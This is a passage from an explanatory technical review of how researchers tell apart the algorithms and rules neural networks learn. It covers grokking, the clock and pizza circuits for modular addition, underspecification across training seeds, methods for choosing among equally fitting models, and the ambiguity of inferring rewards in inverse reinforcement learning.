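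In this account, efficiency also depends on the amount of data. Memorising needs more squared weight for each additional training pair, but the clock does not. Suppose, for illustration, that to produce equally large scores, memorising needs one unit of squared weight per pair and the clock needs 1,000 units in total. Memorising then needs less than the clock with 500 pairs but more with 3,000. Varma and colleagues predicted two effects near the critical dataset size, where the two algorithms need equal squared weight, and found both. In *ungrokking*, a network that had generalised perfectly went back to poor held-out accuracy after further training on a much smaller dataset. In *semi-grokking*, a network trained on a dataset near the critical size showed a delayed improvement in held-out accuracy that stopped partway, in one case at 83%.

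It is less certain that shrinking weights cause grokking in general. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regulariser, but Power and colleagues' division network grokked without weight decay. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) points to work by Kumar and colleagues in which networks grokked modular addition without weight decay while their weights grew, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same pattern. In support of a causal role for weight size, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of equal width began to generalise at nearly the same average weight size, about 0.022. But a common threshold is only a correlation, as *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) observes of earlier evidence. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) adds that finding the general solution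 may be what allows the weights to shrink, and attributes grokking to the size of training updates relative to the weights. Varma and colleagues' successful predictions are good evidence for their account where weight decay is present, but the counterexamples mean that it can't be the whole explanation.

### The pizza algorithm

The clock algorithm multiplies coordinates, and a transformer can use its attention layer to do this. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 59, using 80% of the pairs. In some of these transformers, they replaced the attention scores with a constant, which let the network add the representations of a and b but left it no easy way to multiply them. These networks still learned to answer every question correctly.

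It starts from the same circle as the clock, then takes the midpoint between the two points:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, or exactly opposite, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 4 + 4 and 10 + 10 both give 8. The midpoint for 4 + 4 is at 120° and the one for 10 + 10 is at 300°, on the other side of the centre. Every pair that adds up to 8 has its midpoint on the line through those two points. Each answer has its own line, and the region around each line forms a pair of opposite slices, which is why the algorithm is called *pizza*.

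The network now has to double the angle while ignoring which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values do both. For any angle t,

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

with an error of at most 0.17. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b)
(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · sin w(a+b).

ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The last step is the same as in the clock, and the score for answer c comes out as

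|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends only on the difference between a and b. On one circle with p = 12 and w = 30°, the right answer gets these scores.

| Question | Difference | Clock's score for 8 | Pizza's score for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

For 1 + 7, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, so every answer scores 0 and the pizza algorithm cannot determine the answer. Adding more circles of the same kind does not help when p = 12, because for this pair the factor is 0 when k is odd, and the answers 8 and 2 get equal scores when k is even. The problem is milder for an odd p, because no two numbers are exactly opposite. With p = 59, the factor never falls below about 0.027, and a pair with a small factor on one circle can have a large one on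 another.

Zhong and colleagues also found a more specific remedy in their network, which they call an *accompanying pizza*. It uses a circle with twice the frequency and adds the score

−cos(w(a−b)) · cos w(a+b−c).

For 1 + 7, this gives the answer 8 a value of 1 and the answer 2 a value of −1, which breaks the tie. For 4 + 4, it counts against the right answer, so it needs less weight than the main pizza. At half the weight, the combined factor lies between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair. In the trained network, one circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy and the three main circles together gave 91.4%. The accompanying circles mattered more early in training. Removing them from the finished network lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%.

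### Telling them apart from outside

Multiplying all the scores for a question by the same positive number does not change their order. So once further circles compensate for the weak pairs, clock and pizza networks give the same answers to all 3,481 questions for p = 59. No test that records only answers can distinguish the two, but a test that records output scores can. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

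They also devised two summary measures. *Distance irrelevance* is the variation in the right answers' scores among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the variation over all pairs. It is 0 for a perfect one-circle pizza, whose scores depend only on the difference. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for a standard transformer. In a perfect clock the scores would not vary, leaving the ratio undefined, so the 0.85 reflects irregularities in a real network that the clock formula does not predict.

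The other measure, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how an output score responds to small changes in the representation of a and in that of b. The responses match in the pizza algorithm, which adds the two representations, and generally differ in the clock algorithm. Gradient symmetricity was 99.4% for the constant-attention network and 33.4% for the standard one. Measuring it requires access to the inside of the network, because the inputs are separate symbols and a tester outside cannot move 4 slightly towards 5.

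The architecture affects which algorithm emerges. Zhong and colleagues blended constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions and saw a sharp change from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. In wider networks the change came at a higher share, and at a width of 1,024 they obtained a pizza even with fully ordinary attention. The architecture is therefore evidence of which algorithm a model is running, but not proof. Clock and pizza are also not the only candidates. Only about 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those models for later study.

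The scores also leave some doubt about the mechanism, because a network could run the clock and then multiply its scores by the pizza's factor. Zhong and colleagues in effect rule this out by definition, since they identify a pizza by the pattern in the scores rather than the circuit behind it. They support this choice by showing that any symmetric sum of the sines and cosines of two angles contains the factor cos((x−y)/2), so one would expect the pattern from a network that adds before it does anything else.

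### Counting algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They model this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of evenly spaced candidates, called a *coset*, and only one number below 91 belongs to both sets.

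A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, so McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks use *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. Each frequency gives high scores to a different set of candidates, and the right answer is the one they have in common. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear winner grows only with the logarithm of p. With four random frequencies and p = 113, the right answer scores 4, and their bound implies at least a 50% chance that every other answer scores below 3.6. In clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention, the number of frequencies used closely fitted a logarithmic curve.

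They compare the situation to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a graph. Programmers can write it with different data structures and get very different machine code, yet still call it the same algorithm. If the comparison holds, the number of algorithms in these networks depends on how much detail a researcher considers. The clock and the pizza are one algorithm if the researcher ignores how a network combines the frequencies, but two if the difference between multiplication and absolute values matters. The same choice arises with the summing loop, which could add its numbers upwards from 1 or downwards from n.

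The coarser description is easier to identify from behaviour. If all networks that answer correctly use approximate cosets, correct answers are enough to show that a network uses them, but not which version it is running. This holds only among the networks that training tends to produce, because a stored table of all the answers would behave identically without using approximate cosets.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock as Zhong and colleagues described it does not occur in practice. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and also re-examined Zhong and colleagues' own networks. In both the networks thought to use the clock and those thought to use the pizza, the inputs to the neurons after the attention layer formed the pizza's disc, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation.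 Only networks that received the representations of a and b side by side, rather than added together, formed a torus instead.

This is strong evidence that the two kinds of transformer share an early step, but it does not show that they are the same throughout. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two are very close under all metrics, but their own comparison of gradient symmetricity finds a very strong difference. The difference in distance irrelevance is smaller, and neither measure classifies every network correctly. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting answers, but it still matters for predicting how confident a network will be about pairs on opposite sides of a circle.

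A related dispute concerns other *groups*, systems such as the shuffles of a list, in which any two operations combine into a third and every operation has a reverse. As McCracken and colleagues recount, Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn all such tasks by a generalised clock, which represents each operation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In 2024 Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and concluded that they sort shuffles into cosets, such as the set of all shuffles that move the first item to third place. Both teams had full access to the weights, yet they inferred different algorithms.

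### One algorithm in 154 neurons or 254

Two networks can also use the same algorithm at the finer level of description but spread it over different numbers of neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31, holding out 40% of the pairs. They trained some networks by an ordinary method. For others, they rescaled the training signal so that it was equally strong for every neuron in the first hidden layer. Both groups had the same data and starting weights.

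To count the neurons in use, they took the size aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated

(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ².

For example, four neurons with sizes 1, 1, 0 and 0 give 2² / 2 = 2. By this measure, the ordinary networks used about 154 of their 256 neurons and the equalised ones about 254. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes its outgoing weights but not the network's function, so Sager and colleagues also removed each neuron in turn and measured the effect on the right answer's score. The effects were again much more evenly spread in the equalised networks.

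All the networks appeared to run the clock. Distance irrelevance was at least 0.976 in every one, and adding the pizza formula to the clock formula barely improved the fit to the scores. The clock formula accounted for only 57% of the variation in the ordinary networks' scores and 42% in the equalised networks', so much of what they compute remains unexplained. But the part the formula captured was enough on its own to answer every held-out pair correctly.

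Held-out accuracy was 99.8% for the ordinary networks and 97.6% for the equalised ones, or about one error versus nine in 384 pairs. But the error rate does not reliably indicate how many neurons a network uses. In wider networks, with 2,048 neurons per layer, both methods reached 99.8%, although the ordinary networks used 332 neurons and the equalised ones used 2,046. Output scores did not distinguish the methods either, since they correlated about as strongly between networks trained by different methods as between two ordinary networks with different starting weights.

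The difference showed clearly when Sager and colleagues deleted neurons or retrained the networks on a new operation.

| Test | Ordinary (154 neurons) | Equalised (254 neurons) | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons deleted, most damaging first, before accuracy fell below 50% | 23 | 61 | – |
| Share of neurons deleted, weakest first, with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% | – |
| Epochs to reach 90% on subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
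| Epochs to reach 90% on multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

Deleting neurons is an intervention inside the network, while retraining speed is closer to behavioural evidence. A tester can supply examples of subtraction, start the training procedure and record the answers without looking at a weight. But she needs permission to change the weights, and she is observing a series of networks derived from the original. A complete record of the original network's inputs and outputs does not show how quickly it can be retrained, just as the modulo-4 counter's behaviour did not show what an engineer could do by rewiring it.

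Subtraction was informative because it uses the same frequencies as addition but combines them differently, and the ordinary network had spare neurons it could use to build the new combinations. After Sager and colleagues removed the nearly unused neurons, which left accuracy on addition unchanged, the ordinary network needed 1,204 epochs to learn subtraction instead of 652. Other tasks were much less informative. Both kinds of network learned (a + b + 7) mod 31 quickly, since only the final step had to change, and neither had a consistent advantage.

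Retraining speed can also reflect differences unrelated to the algorithm or the number of neurons, such as how a neuron's weights are scaled. The neurons 3 · ReLU(2x) and 0.3 · ReLU(20x) compute the same function. In plain gradient descent, a small training step at x = 1 changes a neuron's output in proportion to the sum of its squared weights, which is 3² + 2² = 13 for the first and 0.3² + 20² ≈ 400 for the second. The second neuron therefore responds about 31 times as strongly to the same example. Sager and colleagues' result is partly protected against this problem because it held at a third and at three times the original learning rate, and also when they retrained subtraction networks on addition. A tester with one sealed network and no comparable ones could not tell whether it retrained slowly because it had too few spare neurons or because its weights were unfavourably scaled.

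## Underspecification: equal test scores, different rules

In the grokking experiments, held-out pairs distinguished a memorising network from a generalising one, but rival rules often agree on the held-out data too. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many models that score about equally well on new examples from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem to wide attention with examples from photographs, medicine and language. Ordinary test scores leave several functions in the identified set, and seemingly irrelevant details determine which one training returns. One is the *random seed*, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

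Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β per day and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a daily rate of

β − 1/D.

This rate is 0.1, or about 10% a day, both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 and when β = 0.6 and D = 2, so early case counts cannot distinguish the two pairs. But the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD, which is 15% for the first pair and 1.5% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted β and D to simulated early cases, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting program started. Data on how long patients stay infectious would have shown which values were right.

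D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the wrong rule scores better on the training data. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, and a network trained on photographs of such lesions scores better if it uses the ink. All well-trained networks should then share the fault. When the problem is underspecification, a sound rule would score just as well as the faulty one, and networks trained in the same way can differ in which they learn. This suggests testing for underspecification by repeating the training with different random seeds and checking whether the models' scores diverge on inputs unlike the training data.

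### A hundred runs of one language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, ran this experiment with BERT, an early language model. They *fine-tuned* 100 copies of the same pretrained model, which means they trained each copy further on a specific task. The task, from a dataset called MNLI, was to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer.

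A model can do well on MNLI by answering "implies" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. A second dataset, HANS, includes pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. The table shows accuracy over the 100 runs on MNLI and on three kinds of HANS pair, where guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Example of a false implication | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
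| MNLI, held-out pairs | – | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Added prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On MNLI, the models were similar in their individual predictions as well as their average accuracy. Any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs, and all 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs. Nobody could have predicted from these results that some models would reject most of the swapped sentences and others would reject none.

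Every run failed on the passive sentences, so scores on them barely varied between seeds, yet a model that understood passives might have scored just as well on MNLI. Runs may agree because the data determine the rule, or only because the training procedure has a consistent bias. D'Amour and colleagues accept that varying only the seed underestimates the range of models that fit the data.

They repeated the experiment with a larger BERT, which they pretrained five times from scratch and fine-tuned 20 times from each copy. MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, and its rank correlation with HANS accuracy was only 0.07, so choosing the run with the best MNLI score would not have helped to find one that did well on HANS. The pretraining seed also affected the results. Similarly, across 50 networks trained to classify photographs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points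 on ordinary photographs and 2.4 on heavily pixelated ones. Ten networks that diagnosed diabetic eye disease also differed more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data than on images from familiar types.

Some of the spread between runs comes from which examples the test happens to contain. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this noise from real differences between runs, using 1,000 fine-tuned copies each of a smaller and a larger BERT model. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited one. The larger model's figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation was real. This noise cannot explain McCoy and colleagues' results on swapped sentences. Their standard deviation was 17 points, and it would produce at most 5 even on a test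 of just 100 sentences.

The weights of these models show a difference that their MNLI scores miss. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found two groups among McCoy and colleagues' 100 models. The models that did relatively well on word-overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of weight settings where the training loss is low.

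Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) extend the problem to comparisons between methods in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*. They assume that retraining shifts a medical-imaging model's score by a standard deviation of 1 point, a typical figure in the studies they reviewed. The difference between two independently trained models then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points from random seeds alone. Under their formula for outlining organs or tumours, if one method beats another by 1 point, there is about a 24% chance that the other is better, even with an unlimited test set. A larger test set measures the two trained models more precisely, but it doesn't reduce the variation from retraining. Their 1-point figure comes from small datasets, and they expect less variation on larger ones.

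BERT is tiny compared with today's language models, and repeating the full training of a large one a hundred times would be very expensive. Repeating only the fine-tuning is cheaper, but it misses the variation from pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues did find underspecification in an image model that was near the state of the art in 2020, so scale had not removed it by then.

### Counting brackets or nesting them

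It is hard to say exactly which rule a model follows on natural sentences, so Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, chose a task where they could write down the candidate rules. Their networks classify strings of up to 40 round brackets as true or false. Under the *counting* rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The *nesting* rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

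Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a network could answer perfectly using either rule. To find out which rule it had learned, Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((())(". A network that counts brackets would label all of these strings true, while one that checks nesting would label them all false.

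They trained 270 small transformers with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay (the penalty on large weights). For each of these 18 combinations, they used five sets of starting weights and three orders of the data. Every transformer reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind as the training data.

Li and colleagues grouped the networks by their answers to the new strings and found an unexpected third cluster besides the two they had expected. The networks in this third cluster used a *first symbol* rule, answering true if the string began with an opening bracket and false otherwise. These four strings show how the rules differ.

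| String | Kind | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | familiar | true | true | true |
| ((() | familiar | false | false | true |
| ))((())( | new | true | false | false |
| (()))( | new | true | false | true |

The first-symbol rule gives wrong answers on about half of the familiar false strings, so these networks must have used it only on kinds of strings they had never seen. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit useful early in training was left over, and that the network learned to override it on familiar strings but not on new ones. In support of this, many one-layer networks that ended up counting seem to have gone through a first-symbol phase. Using one rule on familiar strings and another on new ones fits the training data, but few people would think to list it as a candidate.

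Depth had a large effect. There were 90 networks of each depth.

| Layers | Counted on every new string | First symbol | Followed nesting on at least 90% | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 72 |

Li and colleagues take the clusters as evidence that a network either follows a rule or does not. This fits the one-layer networks well, since the remaining 11 also came close to pure counting, but it fits the deeper networks less well. Most two-layer networks leaned towards nesting without following it closely, and the three-layer networks varied widely. Only three of the 270 rejected every wrongly ordered string.

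Weight decay made the networks more consistent, but the rule it favoured depended on depth. The 18 networks that learned the first-symbol rule were all among the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay. Every one-layer network trained with it learned the counting rule. In two-layer networks, weight decay favoured the nesting rule, and at the highest setting all of them learned it. In three-layer networks, it favoured counting again. So training does not always favour the simpler rule, unless "simpler" is defined separately for each architecture. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

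Even with all these settings fixed, changing only the seed for the starting weights or only the seed for the data order often moved a network's accuracy on the new strings by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90.

Li and colleagues found a similar split in 79 larger transformers, each with six layers and about 19 million weights, that turned English statements into questions. A network could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", only the main-clause rule gives a grammatical question, while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The networks differed essentially only in their random seeds, and all 79 were perfect on sentences of the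 first kind, but on the second kind they separated into a cluster for each rule.

### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues then asked whether they could predict which rule a network would follow on new data by looking inside it only while it processed familiar data. They looked at its *attention heads*, the units that make up an attention layer. The weights a head assigns to earlier positions in the string show where it takes information from.

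The bracket networks give their answer at a marker at the end of the string. At that marker, some heads separated the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from the rest, giving one group consistently higher weights than the other. The nesting rule depends on this distinction, which the counting rule ignores. Li and colleagues called a head *hierarchical* if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. They predicted that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

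Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the wrongly ordered strings. About a third of the networks that rejected most of these strings lacked the head, so its absence was weaker evidence of how a network would behave than its presence.

Li and colleagues compared prediction methods by the probability that each ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5.

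| Information used | Networks with familiar settings | Networks with a new depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If someone has already tested networks with the same settings, knowing the settings is more useful for predicting how a network will handle new strings than examining its attention. For an untested combination of depth and weight decay, the settings are almost useless, but attention still helps. Both ways of using attention require prior knowledge, however. To look for a hierarchical head, a researcher must already have the nesting rule in mind, and to predict from general attention statistics, they must first fit those statistics to other networks whose behaviour on new strings is known.

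In the question networks, the corresponding sign was a head that focused on the main-clause auxiliary just before the network produced the question. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head, and 76% of those followed the main-clause rule. Li and colleagues also report that 85% of the main-clause networks had one, which implies that about 53 of the 79 followed the rule. The head is therefore only modest evidence for the rule, since predicting the main-clause rule for every network would have been right about 67% of the time.

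A head whose presence predicts that a network follows a rule may not help the network follow it. Li and colleagues tested this by *ablation*, which disables part of a network to see what changes. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. Some hierarchical heads always favour the positions where closing brackets are ahead, and networks with these heads followed nesting less after the ablation, as expected if the heads helped. Other hierarchical heads switch between the two groups of positions, depending on which group the last bracket belongs to. Networks with these heads followed nesting more closely after the ablation, so the switching heads had been working against the rule they predicted.

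Li and colleagues found this reversal when they classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, ablating either kind of head tended to reduce nesting. A quarter of the heads that switched on familiar strings behaved differently on new ones, consistently favouring the positions where closing brackets were ahead. So the reversal is real, but it does not show that the heads behind the predictions generally worked against the rule.

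Ablation on familiar data would have missed all of this, because it lowered accuracy there by only 0.6 points on average. In the question networks, disabling the predictive heads changed almost nothing on either kind of sentence. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may have backup circuits that compensate for disabled parts on familiar data but become unreliable on new data. If so, a small ablation effect and a successful prediction are each only weak evidence about whether a part matters.

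### How many random tests it takes

Suppose that two rules give different answers on one input in 1,000, and that a tester draws inputs at random. The probability that n draws all miss the difference is

(1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ.

If two rules differ on one input in 1,000, a test of 1,000 randomly drawn inputs has about a 37% chance of missing the difference, and it takes about 3,000 draws to reduce that chance to 5%. In general, if the rules differ on a fraction ε of inputs, reaching 5% takes about 3/ε draws, so a difference on one input in a million takes about three million. A single input is enough if the tester can choose one on which the rules disagree.

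The source of the random inputs matters as much as their number. If someone generates 20-bracket strings by tossing a coin for each bracket, about 16% will have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A test with 18 of these random strings has less than a 5% chance of missing the difference between counting and nesting. Li and colleagues' training distribution never produces strings with equal counts in the wrong order, so no number of draws from it would separate the two rules.

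Choosing an input is also difficult, because the tester must know the rival rules. The string "))((())(" separates counting from nesting, but a first-symbol network also answers false and would pass for a nesting network. The tester needs "(()))(" to tell those two apart, but would have no reason to try it without suspecting the first-symbol rule. One string of each kind is enough only if the network follows its rule exactly. A network that follows nesting on 90% of wrongly ordered strings gives the counting answer on the other 10%, so a careful tester would try several strings of each kind.

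### Training several rules and choosing between them

Researchers can train several models that fit the data in different ways and use their disagreements to choose tests, rather than testing one model for unknown faults. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents one such method, called DivDis, and illustrates it with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A network could classify these perfectly by the animal or by the background, and ordinary training tends to produce one that uses whichever feature is more salient.

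DivDis trains one network with two or more separate output layers, each of which must classify the labelled photographs correctly. It also needs a pool of unlabelled photographs from the new setting, on which it pushes the outputs towards statistical independence, so that knowing one output's answer gives no information about another's. If the pool contains each animal on each background equally often, an animal classifier and a background classifier meet this condition. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work as well, because one output could use the same feature as another and give the opposite answer on the new photographs.

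The second stage chooses between the outputs. The program finds the photographs on which the outputs disagree most, such as a cow in the desert, and a person labels them. These photographs play the same role as the chosen input in the previous calculation, except that the program finds them. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a single label was sometimes enough. In tasks where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. A person can also choose without new labels, by checking which part of the image each output relies on.

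DivDis depends on the unlabelled pool and the number of outputs. If every cow in the pool stands on grass and every camel on sand, the animal and background classifiers agree on every image, so DivDis does not push its outputs towards these two rules. With two outputs and a pool of wrongly ordered bracket strings, DivDis might find the counting and first-symbol rules but miss the nesting rule, and the labels would then only identify the better of two wrong rules.

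*Test-time adaptation* adjusts a trained model to new inputs without using labels, which are not always available once the model is in use. It typically does this by making the model's predictions more confident. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, show that this process is underspecified as well. They adapted one image classifier to blurred photographs five times, changing only the seed. The final *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that the adaptation reduces, was almost the same each time, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Choosing the run with the lowest entropy would have given an accuracy of only 34.6%.

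Shamsi and colleagues keep three adapted versions of the model, push them apart during adaptation and average their predictions. Across 15 kinds of image corruption, with the photographs arriving one at a time, average accuracy rose from 60.6% for a single version to 62.2% with plain averaging and about 63% with the versions pushed apart. Running three versions takes roughly three times as much computation. The method needs no labels because it doesn't require choosing a version, but if two of the three rely on the same misleading feature, the average probably will too. D'Amour and colleagues warned in 2020 that averaging models that fit equally well is not guaranteed to beat carefully choosing one.

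Choosing between these rules requires information that the original data lack. It can come from labels on disputed inputs, such as whether "))((())(" should count as true, or from knowledge of which features should not matter, such as the time of day when predicting kidney injury from hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues found that one such model's predictions did depend partly on the time of day, to an extent that varied with the seed. In a preliminary test, a version trained without time stamps predicted equally well on ordinary test data. When a problem comes from underspecification, ruling out a bad rule need not reduce accuracy, because a better rule fits the data just as well.

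## Inferring a goal from an agent's choices

The networks described so far classify inputs or do arithmetic. Other models steer a robot, play a game or carry out a task in many steps. People usually want to know what goal such behaviour serves, but several goals can fit the same actions, just as several rules can fit the same answers.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step, and a training method searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and tries to find the reward function that the behaviour maximises. Engineers use it for tasks such as driving, which people can demonstrate more easily than define, and biologists use it to study animals.

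### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

At each moment the agent is in a *state* s, takes an *action* a and arrives in a new state s′. The *dynamics* of the environment give the probability of each s′, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *return* of a journey is

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where Rₜ is the reward for step t. An optimal policy has the highest average return.

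Suppose that a robot at a depot can drive straight home, for a reward of 5, or drive to a shop for nothing and then take a parcel home for 8. With γ = 0.9, the trip via the shop returns 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the robot goes to the shop. An observer who knows γ and assumes that the robot chose well learns only that

x + 0.9y ≥ z,

where x, y and z are the rewards for driving to the shop, from the shop to home, and straight home. Infinitely many rewards satisfy this. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem in its modern form in 2000, showed that optimal behaviour always constrains the rewards through linear inequalities of this kind.

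Setting all three rewards to zero satisfies both the inequality and its reverse. An agent that cares about nothing may do anything, so no behaviour can rule out indifference. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require a method to find the right reward only for agents that care about something.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, just as counting payments in cents instead of dollars doesn't change which is largest. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the best policy if the process never ends. With γ = 0.9, an extra 1 per step adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to the return of every policy. But the robot's journey ends at home after one or two steps. If we subtracted 10 from every reward, driving straight home would return −5 and going via the shop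 would return −10 + 0.9 × (−2) = −11.8, so the robot should now skip the shop.

A less obvious change is *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with 0 for a state where the process ends, and replace the reward for each step by

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The return of a journey under R′ is its return under R plus

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Here γΦ(s₁) cancels −γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) cancels −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, and γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. The total discounted reward of every journey from s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and two colleagues published this result in 1999.

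For the robot, let Φ be 10 at the shop and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to shop | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Shop to home | 8 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| Depot to home | 5 | 5 |
| Return via the shop | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 9 − 0.9 × 2 = 7.2 |

Someone who read R′ as a description of what the robot wants would conclude that it likes reaching the shop and dislikes coming home, whereas R suggests that it goes to the shop only to bring the parcel home.

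### Preference, anti-preference or habit

So far the observer has assumed that the agent chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into a policy and includes the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy, p(R). If an agent always picks A over B, at least three pairs of planner and reward fit that behaviour.

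| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | rational, prefers A |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | anti-rational, prefers B |
| Picks A regardless of reward | 0 | 0 | habit, no preference |

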